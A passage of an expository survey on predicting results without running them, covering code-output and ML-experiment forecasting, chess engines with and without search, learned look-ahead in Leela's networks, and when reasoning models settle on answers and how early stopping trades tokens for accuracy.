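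On all 76 problems, running the code scored 74.3% and working through pseudocode scored 69.1%. A vote that combined the two scored 81.6%. The two methods tend to fail on different problems, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes.

### Experiments that take hours

The case for prediction is much stronger when a run is expensive. Programs that train machine-learning models can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a set of tasks from data-science competitions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 of these tasks. They formed 18,438 pairs of programs for the same task and asked models which of the two would score higher:

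| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Running both programs | 72.2% |

Running the programs doesn't perfectly predict their final scores, because each program tests itself on part of the data it was given, and the final score comes from other data. DeepSeek's predictions take seconds, and their accuracy is about halfway between chance and that of a run that takes hours. Reasoning accounts for some of the improvement over chance. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek was right 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% when it answered directly.

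No amount of reasoning can reliably predict a result that depends on information the model lacks. In CRUXEval, the function and input in the prompt fully determine the output, so running the function only saves the work of deriving it. But the result of a machine-learning experiment also depends on the training data, which the predicting model hasn't seen. For example, a method may fail because many of the labels are wrong, which the code wouldn't reveal.

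Zheng and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve when it is given information about the data. With only the task description and the code, its accuracy was 56.7%. Adding a written report on the data, which might show that only 8.5% of the examples belong to one of the two classes, raised accuracy to 61.3%. An irrelevant report made almost no difference. The researchers had to run a short script on the data to produce the reports, so part of the model's success depended on running some code first.

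Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models can predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. They collected pairs of ideas and their results from published papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. With access to older papers, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the test pairs right. After training on the 6,000 pairs, it got 77% right.

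The first figure isn't quite as bad as it looks, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea both times. A model that guessed at random on each question would score only 25% under that rule, though one that followed a consistent but irrelevant preference would score 50%.

Writing out steps didn't help with judging research ideas. GPT-4.1 reached 77% when trained to name the winner directly, but only 48% when trained to write out its reasoning first. The reasoning in the training examples came from GPT-4.1 itself, and the researchers kept only examples that ended in the right answer. With two possible answers, poor reasoning often ends in the right one by luck, so this filter keeps a lot of it. When a model traces a program, the code determines the steps to write, but nobody has a reliable procedure for judging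 research ideas.

Human experts also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs from their own fields. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 60.0%. With so few pairs, that is only two correct answers fewer than the system.

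Results from published papers may also contain clues unrelated to an idea's quality, since researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones. Wen and colleagues found that the system did about equally well whether or not the newer idea had won, but they can't rule out other clues of this kind. A better test used unpublished ideas, which took researchers an average of 103 hours each to implement. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

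A predictor with this accuracy can't replace experiments, but it can help choose which ones to run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using much smaller models, with eight billion parameters, to shortlist ideas. But choosing from a longer list is harder than choosing between two. When Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rank five programs, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

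They nevertheless built an agent that writes ten candidate programs at a time and runs only the one it predicts will do best. That program's real score then guides the next round, so a bad prediction wastes one run but doesn't mislead the agent for long. On five scientific tasks, the agent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time an agent without predictions needed, and it considered 3.2 times as many programs. It also did 6% better on average, measured by the share of human competitors it beat.

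## Choosing a chess move without looking ahead

The agent at the end of the last section guesses which of ten programs will do best and runs only that one. Chess engines combine guessing and checking in much the same way. We can easily measure what each part contributes, because the same neural network can play with or without checking its guesses.

### How an engine searches

A player usually has about 30 legal moves. If each side takes two turns, the game can continue in roughly 810,000 (30<sup>4</sup>) ways. With three turns each, the number is about 729 million. Search means explicitly trying out such continuations before choosing a move. Engines can't follow them all to the end of the game, so they stop at some point and estimate each side's chances from there.

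Suppose White can either capture a pawn or make a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | White's chances at first sight | White's chances after each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 70% | 75% or 30% |
| Quiet move | 55% | 60% or 52% |

Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the capture is really worth 30% and the quiet move 52%. Looking one turn further has reversed the first impression. Once the engine has found that the quiet move is worth at least 52%, it can reject the capture as soon as it finds one reply that cuts the capture's value to 30%, without checking Black's other replies. Stockfish, which usually wins computer chess championships, relies on this shortcut and uses a small, fast neural network for its estimates.

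AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero use larger networks to make two kinds of guess. The value network estimates how the game will end from a position. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search. An engine can play without search by choosing the move with the highest probability, much as an AI model can answer a question directly, without intermediate steps.

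### How the guesses and the search improve each other

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this kind of engine learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs a series of simulations, called a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position, where the value network estimates the outcome. Moves with a higher policy probability or better estimated outcomes get more simulations. The engine then plays the move that received the most simulations.

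Suppose the policy network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, so after 400 simulations the visits are 60, 320 and 20. The engine plays the second move, and the shares of the visits (15%, 80% and 5%) become the training target for the policy network. The loss is

−(0.15 × ln 0.6 + 0.8 × ln 0.3 + 0.05 × ln 0.1) = 1.15

and it would fall to 0.61 if the network gave exactly the target probabilities. The value network learns from the final result of the game.

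The policy network therefore learns to guess the search's result. This is distillation, with the search as the slower process. The next search starts from a better guess and wastes fewer simulations on bad moves, so its result improves and gives the network a better target.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried distillation with a fixed teacher. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, a computation that would take a single machine about 8,864 days. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

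To play, the engine runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have remembered most of the answers.

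A network learned more from scores for all the moves than from the best move alone. In a smaller experiment using networks with nine million parameters, one trained on the scores solved 83.3% of the puzzles, and one trained only to name Stockfish's choice solved 65.7%. There are about 30 times as many scores as best moves, but the network trained on scores still played much better when both had the same number of training examples. The scores also show how bad the other moves are, which can't be learned from the best move alone.

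Among networks with the same number of parameters, going from 8 to 16 layers raised the share of puzzles solved from 79.5% to 81.3%, but going to 32 layers lowered it back to 79.5%.

### How much search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between engines. These are the ratings:

| Engine | Policy network alone | Every legal move scored | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
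| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| New transformer | | 2299 | |

The transformer's teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, got 2711.

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−difference / 400</sup>)

Leela gains 566 points from search, so Leela with search should score about 96% against its own policy network, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The same formula gives 98% for AlphaZero, which gains 693 points, and 91% for Stockfish against its student.

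Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between different engines, since their training and inputs differ. Comparing different ways of choosing a move with the same engine avoids most of this problem. The policy network needs one evaluation per move, scoring every legal move takes about 30, and the search takes about 400. For Leela, going from one evaluation to 30 adds 126 points, and going from 30 to 400 adds another 440. AlphaZero's gains are 215 and 478. A search can concentrate its evaluations on promising lines, while scoring every move uses as many evaluations on bad moves as on good ones.

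The transformer doesn't save much computation either. It took 57 milliseconds per move, while its teacher took 1,525, but Leela completed its 400 simulations in 116 milliseconds and was 559 points stronger than the transformer.

### Is this really grandmaster chess without search?

The transformer was rated 2895 over 174 games against humans, but only 2299 over 228 games on the same website, nearly all against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, an online post, questioned the claim of grandmaster-level play. The researchers replied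 that they had unpublished results to support it, and an update to the post accepts that the engine is as good as described. The claim still holds only for play against humans, as the paper acknowledges.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gives every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or thirty, and the network has no memory of its earlier moves. As a result, it can start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw or lose. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever it and the network both rated all five above 99%. The engine that played on Lichess therefore used some search, but only in games it was already winning.

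Scoring every legal move also resembles searching one move deep, and Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe it that way in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Ruoss and colleagues say only that their engine uses no explicit search. But this kind of search isn't necessary for playing at that level. Monroe and Chalmers trained a 240-million-parameter network whose policy output alone reached a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, with a thirtieth of the computation. Scoring every move raised their network's rating only to 2385.

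Leela's networks had already reached this level. Its policy network was about as strong as the transformer with one evaluation per move, and its value network was 119 points stronger when both scored every move. Ruoss and colleagues reply that Leela's developers adapted their networks to chess to build the strongest possible engine, while they themselves wanted to test whether an ordinary transformer could learn to approximate a complex search algorithm from examples. They found that it largely could, but not completely, and they don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

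### Future moves inside the network

An engine without search may still look ahead inside a single forward pass, much as a language model can work through a few steps without writing them out. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in a 15-layer version of Leela's network that processes each of the 64 squares as a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the rook move before choosing the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice.

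The researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied one square's activations from a run on the changed board into a run on the original. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move about as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares not involved in the change or the player's two moves was much smaller.

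They also found a part of layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. When they set a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the odds of the correct move fell sharply in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple formula trained on the activations predicted the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

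This is good evidence that the network represents its own next move and uses it. The evidence comes from hard puzzles that the network gets right, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves and to puzzles with two good lines. Counting each player's turn as a move, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to detect and seems to be near the limit. Disturbing the squares that one line depends on often made the network switch to the other line, which suggests that it processes at least two lines in one pass.

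### Correct moves that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well the same network would play if it had to choose a move after each layer. Its rating was 1117 three layers before the end, then rose to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268. But they found thousands of puzzles where an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first and the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

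The signs of looking ahead were still present in these cases. In most of them, the solution began with a check or a capture, often as part of a sacrifice, and the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment added 519 correct answers and lost 129. The network seems to have learned that safe moves are usually better, which is sensible in most games but wrong in many puzzles.

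Looking one move further would often have been enough to correct the network's choice. In 97% of the puzzles with a lost solution, the value output estimated a better chance for the player after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This probably helps explain why Leela solves 88.6% of the puzzles in the tournament study with its policy network and 95.9% when it scores every legal move. The full engine also finds the lost solutions with enough search, but the mistaken guess slows the search.

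In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They split its activations into thousands of simpler components and identified those that contribute most to each candidate move. For the two most likely moves in a position, the two sets of components overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to work on different moves largely in parallel.

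They also tested BT4 without search on puzzles with a forced checkmate:

| Moves to checkmate | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

A mate in five takes nine turns, because the name counts only the winning side's moves. The failure rate rises from one in 250 to almost three in ten. Even the higher rate is impressive for a single forward pass, but a player who relies on one will miss many long combinations.

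BT4 can even miss a checkmate in one. In a position that Lin and colleagues examined, it gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the queen move's probability rose to 91.7%. The pawn had apparently led BT4 to give too much weight to defense. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

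### Unusual positions

A search works from the rules, so it should cope with positions unlike those in ordinary games, while a network's guesses depend more on the positions in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed all training positions in which a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour or more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as a second queen from a promoted pawn.

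The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them in unfamiliar positions. It made a legal move at least 97% of the time in those taken from real games, and it solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings help little. In games against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network rated 115 points above the third-weakest version at ordinary chess but 124 points below it at Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues saw a similar drop with their smallest transformer, whose rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

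The network of Mészáros and colleagues got nearly the same rating in both games on Lichess, 1550 and 1571, where many of its opponents were human. The researchers suggest that humans also depend on familiar patterns and openings, so an unfamiliar start hurts both sides. Stockfish, by contrast, searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position.

### Better guesses for a better search

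The strongest engines use improved networks to support search instead of replacing it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer that adapts its attention to the way chess pieces move. A rook, for example, may have more to do with a square on the far side of the board than with the squares next to it. Using this design in Leela added more than 100 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of at least 64% against the older version. It also led to tournament victories over Stockfish, in games where Leela still used search.

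A good guess can also be right about a position that a search misjudges. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was in trouble but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. Their network assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that holds the draw and correctly rated the position as drawn. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions but rated its own position as easily winning, and it went on overestimating its chances for more than 100 moves. Proving that a fortress holds may require looking much further ahead than any search can, but the pattern is visible on the board.

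Search adds almost nothing when the task is to predict what a human will play. The right answer is whatever move the person chose, and deeper analysis of the position doesn't reveal that. A system called Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves correctly without search and 55.9% with it. The Chessformer design reached 57.1% without search, using less than a quarter of Allie's parameters.

### Small errors and blunders

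Approximate guesses are more useful in chess than in multiplication. One wrong digit makes a product wrong, but a chess position often has several moves that are nearly equally good. In ordinary positions, the network of Mészáros and colleagues picked Stockfish's top move 56% of the time and one of its top three 79%. Playing the second-best move may only lower the chance of winning from 55% to 54%, and the opponent will probably make similar errors.

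This tolerance ends when only one move works or when one move loses at once. Suppose a player makes a serious blunder on just 1% of moves. Over 40 moves, the chance of at least one blunder is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 33%. Whether a blunder loses the game depends on the opponent, because a human with seconds left may overlook the refutation, but an engine that searches rarely will.

Ruoss and colleagues asked strong players to review their transformer's games, and they found that in most of its losses to other programs, it lost because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop took a pawn on h3. White then moved a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to capture it. The transformer lost the bishop four turns after a roughly level position, and even a search without any shortcuts would have needed to check only about 810,000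 sequences of moves to foresee the loss.

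## Answers that reasoning models reach before they finish

A chess engine's first guess and its search are separate, so researchers can switch one off and measure the other. A reasoning model does everything in one text, where some parts may be work it needs and others may go over an answer it already has. Researchers have to look at what the model would answer partway through to tell these parts apart.

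### Three ways to find an early answer

The most direct way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to force it to answer early. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off after a certain step, adds the marker that normally ends it and a phrase such as "the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Repeating this after every step shows when the answer stops changing.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations partway through its reasoning. Researchers train it on traces (complete records of a model's reasoning) whose final answers they already know. The probe can then make predictions while the model produces a new trace, without interrupting the model.

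In resampling, the experimenter keeps the reasoning up to a certain step and has the model rewrite the rest many times. The share of reruns that end in the right answer estimates the model's chance of success from that step. Unlike a forced answer, a rerun lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers.

Here is an invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6:

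| Last step written | Forced answer | Chance of 33 when forced | Reruns that end in 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 9% | 88% |
| 1. 25 of them are divisible by 4. | 25 | 8% | 88% |
| 2. 16 are divisible by 6, which makes 41. | 41 | 12% | 87% |
| 3. But that counts the 8 multiples of 12 twice. | 33 | 95% | 98% |
| 4. So the answer is 41 − 8 = 33. | 33 | 98% | 99% |
| 5. Wait, should I subtract the multiples of 24 instead? | 33 | 96% | 97% |
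| 6. No, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, so 33 is right. | 33 | 99% | 99% |

The forced answer changes to 33 at step 3 and stays there, so half of the steps come after the answer has stopped changing. The reruns mostly end in 33 even from the start, because this model can usually do the steps. The two columns measure different things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating them as the same.

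### Answers that settle abruptly

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Confidence in the answer usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In the invented trace, it is step 3.

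Gemma often reached the boundary, where its answer settled, after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 reached a different answer, like the 41 in the example. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

The models didn't have these answers before they began reasoning. Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model was already right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. In the remaining traces, the model needed the first part of its reasoning but apparently not the rest.

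To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces at random. In one version they cut the trace off at the boundary and changed numbers in the part they kept. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. These are the shares of runs that still gave the original answer:

| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
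| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second version leaves the correct first part for the model to read. Even so, heavy changes after the boundary altered the answer 28% of the time. The model does use the later steps, but they usually agree with the answer and so don't change it.

Tests of this kind can also make the place where the answer is written look like the place where the work happens. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that changing the last third of worked solutions to school word problems cut a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the line that stated the answer, the same kind of change cut accuracy by only 4 points. The effect almost disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

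Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, included questions that a model can answer without reasoning. They report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
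|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

The table excludes changes that the model soon reversed. On mathematics, reasoning changed the answer about three times out of four, so the claim in the paper's title fits tool choice much better than it fits calculation.

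A model can also start with a wrong answer and keep it throughout its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that predicts real-world events. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

### No plan for the whole route

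If models often settled their answers in advance, their activations should contain traces of those answers when the reasoning starts. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces on 12 tasks. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model that they had taught to reason about these tasks.

One task is to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models count through the list. During the count, the probe on Qwen3-32B gave the correct answer a probability of 50–52%, no better than chance, and this jumped to 94% only at the very end. A partial count doesn't help predict the answer, because one more occurrence turns "even" into "odd". Another multi-step task is to decide whether two points lie on the same loop. There, the answer appeared only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

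The probes also did badly at predicting how the reasoning would continue. Their five guesses usually included the right token for each of the next two positions, but they were less accurate for later tokens. They couldn't reliably predict the total length of the reasoning, except on tasks where that length depends on the length of the input.

On common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe could detect a hint of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all tasks, though, this hint was less accurate than the model's direct answer, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a vague gist rather than the result of a plan made in advance.

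The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose a problem takes 500 tokens of necessary work. A model that then writes 2,000 tokens of checks reaches its answer 20% of the way through its reasoning, while a model that writes 500 tokens of checks reaches it at 50%. In both cases the answer appears only when the necessary work is done, as in the counting task. A boundary early in the trace can therefore result from the amount the model writes afterwards, even if the model needed all the work before it.

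### Easy questions and hard ones

On easy questions, a model may have the answer before it writes anything. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether that reasoning had indicated an answer yet.

On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the reader could. On one history question, the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three measures started near chance for R1 and rose together. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for GPT-OSS.

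Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In a version of R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues disagree about the cause, finding that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Their choice of traces may explain this, since they left out every question that a model can answer without reasoning, which removes most of the easy ones. In the remaining traces, the boundary's position partly reflects how much each model writes after it has finished the work, which could well be a habit from training.

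*Legibility is Not Interpretability* separately tests which steps matter. The researchers reran each step 50 times for small Qwen3 models that wrote out their steps with the built-in reasoning mode off. They counted a step as consequential if, with at least 95% confidence, it changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Almost every response to the harder AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while fewer responses did on GSM8K and MATH-500. Such steps were rare overall, making up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model.

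We'd expect this if models settle easy questions early, but it's weak support, because reruns would give the same results whether a model already has the answer or reliably works it out. In the three-cup shell game, for example, GPT-4.1 almost always found the ball with written steps but did no better than chance without them. Reruns from any point would almost always succeed, so no step would count as consequential, even though the model needs the steps.

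### What single steps do to the chance of success

Reruns are more informative on problems that a model solves only some of the time. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used 128 reruns from each point to follow the chance of success through traces on AIME 2024. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer, on problems the model didn't always solve. The table gives the share of these traces with each pattern, in percent:

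| Model | Rises without setbacks | Sharp fall | Sharp rise | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 | 41 | 55 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 9.5 | 62 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 40 | 37 | 5 |

The researchers prove that, averaged over all correct traces, the chance of success can't fall from one token to the next. Individual traces are much less orderly. Sharp falls often come from an approach that looks promising but leads nowhere, and the model succeeds only by later abandoning it. A rise at the very end usually means a lucky guess. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long argument unrelated to its final answer, 80, and then wrote that it was guessing.

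The steps that matter to a model can be ones a person would find easy. In one problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a café for t minutes. The outing takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometres per hour, and 2 hours and 24 minutes at s + 2. The problem asks how long it takes at s + ½. The difficult part is combining the two equations to find that s = 2.5, but this step raised a small Qwen2.5 model's chance of success only slightly. The large rise came from the easy part that follows, working out that t = 24 and that 9 kilometres at 3 kilometres per hour take 180 minutes, for a total of 204 minutes.

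Bachmann and colleagues also gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of a reasoning trace by the stronger Qwen3-32B. With only the first 20% of the trace, the weaker model could solve some problems it had failed before. The early part of such a trace must therefore contain progress toward the answer, even when it doesn't yet contain the answer itself.

### When the measurements mislead

Models are rarely forced to answer partway through their reasoning, and the results can be odd when they are. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500 problems after the first tenth. The model was right 34% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 82% when it continued freely from the same point.

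In one problem, the model had to evaluate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations were right, but the forced answer was 50 until 80% of the reasoning was over. In another, the model had to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2<sup>x</sup>. Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. The forced answer was 4, a result from partway through the calculation.

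Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it. The missing minus sign partly supports this, since the model had probably found −50 well before the end. But for most problems, a simpler explanation is that the model hadn't worked out the answer yet and did so when allowed to continue. Its accuracy with an uninterrupted trace was also 82%, so the free continuations may show only that the first tenth of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy. The same objection applies to their estimate that 52–88% of reasoning tokens come after the answer is recoverable.

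Forcing an answer can also make it look settled too soon. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept considering alternatives.

Probes have a different weakness, because they can find information that the model doesn't use. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use for its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond questions, a probe of the model's activations at the end of the prompt identified the stated limit about 94% of the time. Yet when that limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length of the reasoning only rose from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens. Similarly, a probe that predicts an answer early doesn't prove that the model is relying on that answer.

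### Stopping early

If the answer really has settled, stopping at that point should save tokens and cost little accuracy. Researchers have tested this with probes that signal when to stop. The last column compares the accuracy with that of the full reasoning:

| Model and method | Test | Reasoning saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe (Boppana and colleagues) | MMLU | 68% | 97% |
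| DeepSeek-R1, probe (Boppana and colleagues) | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b, quick to stop (Scalena and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 39% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, slower to stop (Scalena and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe (Scalena and colleagues) | ZebraLogic | 6% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B, forced after the first tenth (Wang and Zhu) | MATH-500 | 90% | 41% |

Datta and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B. Their probe saved 500 tokens per question while accuracy fell by less than 2%. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4%.

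Stopping early saves the least reasoning when the model reaches its answer late. On the logic puzzles, it saved only 6% and still lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. A probe also works better than a fixed rule, because some questions need far more reasoning than others. When Scalena and colleagues cut every MATH-500 trace at a fixed fraction of its length, accuracy fell from 80% to as low as 57%.

Carlon and colleagues measured what reasoning is worth under fixed token limits. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B got these scores:

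| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No added limit | 76.8% |

If a trace finished within the token limit, the researchers kept the model's own answer. Otherwise, they forced the model to give one. The last three quarters of the largest limit, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, brought only about a fifth of the improvement. The forced answers depended on the reasoning for each question, because accuracy fell by about 18 points when the researchers substituted reasoning from a different question.

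Asking a model for short reasoning often works better than interrupting long reasoning. The gpt-oss models have settings for low, medium and high effort. Carlon and colleagues let a model finish at low or medium effort, then cut off its high-effort reasoning on the same question at the same length. Answers from the finished reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. High-effort reasoning could still be more accurate when allowed to finish.

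Xu and colleagues tried skipping the reasoning altogether by making Qwen3-32B answer directly whenever their probe was confident within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, the model skipped the reasoning on an average of only 2.8% of questions across all tasks, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. The share was 16.2% for commonsense questions, 1.2% for GPQA questions and zero for digit-counting problems.

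### Checks that change nothing

Much of what models write after the commitment boundary reads like checking, with words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Scalena and colleagues found that such passages had almost no effect on the forced answer. They caution that the passages may still serve purposes that the test doesn't measure.

Boppana and colleagues looked at moments when R1 reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something. These occurred 2.0 times per hundred steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5 times in the others. This suggests that the changes of direction often reflect real uncertainty, though the researchers found no consistent link between when a model reconsiders and when the probe's prediction shifts.

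The wording of a model's checks is a poor guide to which ones matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a geometry problem in which a model twice wrote, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching the right answer didn't change. The second time, it found a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

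A useful check will usually confirm a model's answer rather than change it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time before it checks its work, and the check corrects half of the errors and leaves all other answers unchanged. The check then changes the answer in 5% of traces. Skipping it would save tokens but double the error rate from 5% to 10%.

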